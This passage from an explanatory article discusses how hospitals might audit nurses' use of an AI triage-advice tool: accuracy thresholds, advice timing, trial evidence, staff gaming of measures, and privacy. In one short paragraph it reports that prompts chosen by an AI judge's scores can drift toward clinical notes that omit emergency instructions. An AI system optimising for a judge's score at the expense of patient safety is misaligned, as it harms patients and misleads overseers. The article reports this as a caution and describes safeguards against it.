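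Ordinary triage often falls well short of 90% accuracy. *A review of triage accuracy and future direction* describes expert reviews of real cases in which nurses chose the right triage level 58.7%, 68.3% and 76.9% of the time. In the two studies that reported underestimates, nurses underestimated urgency for 17.6% and 12% of patients. A tool that raised accuracy from 65% to 80% would be a large improvement but would still fail a 90% threshold. Auditors can therefore learn more from a comparison with nurses who work without advice than from a fixed target.

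Lee's formulas also treat an error of one level like an error of three. The audit needs a separate count of urgent misses, meaning patients whom the experts place at level 1 or 2 and the nurse places at level 3 or lower. A department could set these thresholds before collecting any data:

| Measure | What triggers action |
|---|---|
| Urgent misses | More than 5 points above the group without advice: suspend the tool |
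| Overall accuracy | Below the group without advice: investigate |
| Accept-on-wrong | More than 15 points higher when nurses see the advice immediately than when they answer first: review the interface |
| Switches to right advice after a wrong first answer | Below 50% for any type of patient named in advance: review the training |
| The tool's own error rate | More than 15 points above unaided nurses for any type of patient named in advance: restrict the tool |
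| Total effort | More minutes per patient than without the tool: review the workflow |

The auditor should name the types of patient in advance, because a search through dozens of groups would probably turn up a bad result by chance. Staying within the thresholds wouldn't prove that the tool is safe. If nurses alone miss 10% of urgent patients, the auditor would need about 450 urgent patients in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points, and more after allowing for similarities among cases handled by the same nurse.

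### Three results and three changes

Lee links each measure to possible remedies. In the triage audit, three different results would call for different ones:

| Result | Likely problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool is wrong, nurses accept its level in 33 of 60 cases if they see it immediately and 18 of 60 if they answer first. Both groups accept about 90% of right advice. | Early advice discourages nurses from forming their own view | Interface: show the advice after the nurse enters a level |
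| For older patients with infections, the tool corrects a wrong first level in 40 cases, but nurses switch in only 12. | Nurses don't recognise when the tool is the better guide | Training: practise on such cases, with the right answers afterwards |
| For pregnant patients, the tool is wrong in 18 of 40 cases and unaided nurses in 6 of 40. | The tool is a poor guide for this group | Limits of use: stop displaying advice for pregnant patients |

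Overall accuracy could be the same in all three situations. The interface change is justified only because nurses who answer first still accept about as much correct advice.

A limit on when a tool may be used has to depend on something staff know when the patient arrives. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested triage tools for patients on 10,030 cases and found that they underestimated urgency most often at level 1, the most urgent. One version assigned 45.1% of level 1 patients to level 3 or a less urgent level. A hospital can't turn such a tool off for level 1 patients, because the tool is supposed to determine the level. It would have to find a complaint or vital sign shared by the cases the tool underestimates. The paper cautions that its examples show disagreement with the recorded levels, which may be wrong.

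The department should test each change on new patients, since it chose the change to fit the old ones. It should also repeat the measures that were satisfactory before, because a redesigned interface could solve one problem and cause another. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they corrected AI systems after a mistake. The systems fixed the mistake 73.6% of the time after a detailed correction, compared with 24.8% after a bare rejection, but new and unrelated safety problems followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections and 19.7% of the rejections.

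After the main audit, smaller reviews may be enough to reveal a decline. Auditors of the Manchester Triage System, another five-level scale, check a random 2% of assessments and discuss the results with individual staff, according to *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*. Reviews can also improve the scale. In one of AHRQ's examples, nurses found a problem with the heart-rate criteria in the first version of the Emergency Severity Index, and its developers revised them.

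### Whether the measures predict safe use

Nobody has shown that a team with good scores on Lee's measures will be safe in use, and Lee presents the framework as a starting point that still needs testing in each field. The Kenyan trial is a reason for caution because AI advice improved clinicians' recorded decisions without clearly reducing treatment failure. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that clinicians with AI advice had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect.

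The trial did not test Lee's formulas, and a modest benefit is still possible. One of its interaction measures may help explain the result. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered their response justified in 28.4%. Much of the useful advice may therefore never have affected patients' care, though this doesn't prove that following it would have prevented treatment failures.

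Checking measures against later outcomes is the best reply to this objection, but it takes a lot of data. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would require more than 100,000 patients. Several hospitals could pool their records and test whether nurses who accept more wrong advice in one quarter miss more urgent patients in the next. If those nurses don't miss more, hospitals have little reason to keep using acceptance of wrong advice to judge readiness.

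Logs also don't show what people were thinking. Lee interprets the delay before a nurse accepts or overrides advice as a sign of hesitation, but an arriving ambulance may have interrupted the nurse. In Kenya, a clinician who left a note unchanged may have rejected the advice, already agreed with it or never read it. Auditors can ask nurses about a few recent cases while they still remember them, and plant errors in practice cases. Neither method reveals exactly what someone was thinking, but other explanations are less likely when logs, interviews and planted errors all support the same conclusion.

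### Gaming and surveillance

Staff may change their behaviour to improve a measure without improving care. If managers reward nurses only for avoiding urgent misses, a nurse can mark almost everyone as level 2. Her figures will look excellent, but patients who really are at level 2 will wait in a much longer queue. For a similar reason, AHRQ warns against auditing the number of resources, such as tests, that patients actually used. The Emergency Severity Index uses the number a patient will probably need to separate the less urgent levels, but auditing the actual number would encourage nurses to concentrate on counting resources, which is not the most important part of triage.

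Software can drift in the same way. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe teams that use an AI judge to score clinical notes and keep the prompt whose notes score highest. If the judge doesn't check for emergency instructions, the winning prompt may produce notes that omit them. The researchers recommend testing the new version on cases that weren't used to choose it, with assessors who don't know which version produced the notes they are reading.

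Auditors can make gaming harder by pairing measures so that gaming one worsens the result on another. A nurse who marks everyone as level 2 would do badly on a count of patients rated too urgent, and one who rejects all advice would do badly on a measure of how often nurses accept correct advice. Hospitals can also keep the review sample secret until after the shift and avoid tying pay to any single figure. However, staff who don't know how managers judge them may trust the audit less.

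Detailed logs can also be used for surveillance. A manager could use a record of every pause and override to rank nurses by speed or discipline one for disagreeing with the software. Nurses who expect this have a reason to agree with the software. Lee recommends combining and anonymising data where privacy is a concern, but fully anonymous data can't show a particular nurse which patients she tends to misjudge.

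Access limits can preserve some of that benefit. An auditor outside the nurses' line of management could hold the key to their coded identities, give each nurse her own results and show managers only group figures. The hospital could delete the detailed traces after the audit and bar their use in discipline except in cases of serious danger to patients. Nurses can also take part in the review. At one hospital described by AHRQ, three nurses a week each chose five charts at random and discussed them with a specialist, and the whole staff then received the misjudged cases as teaching material.

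Coded names do little to hide nurses' identities in a small department, because anyone with the staff rota can work out who was on duty at a given time. Managers' reports should therefore leave out exact times and results for any group with only a few nurses.
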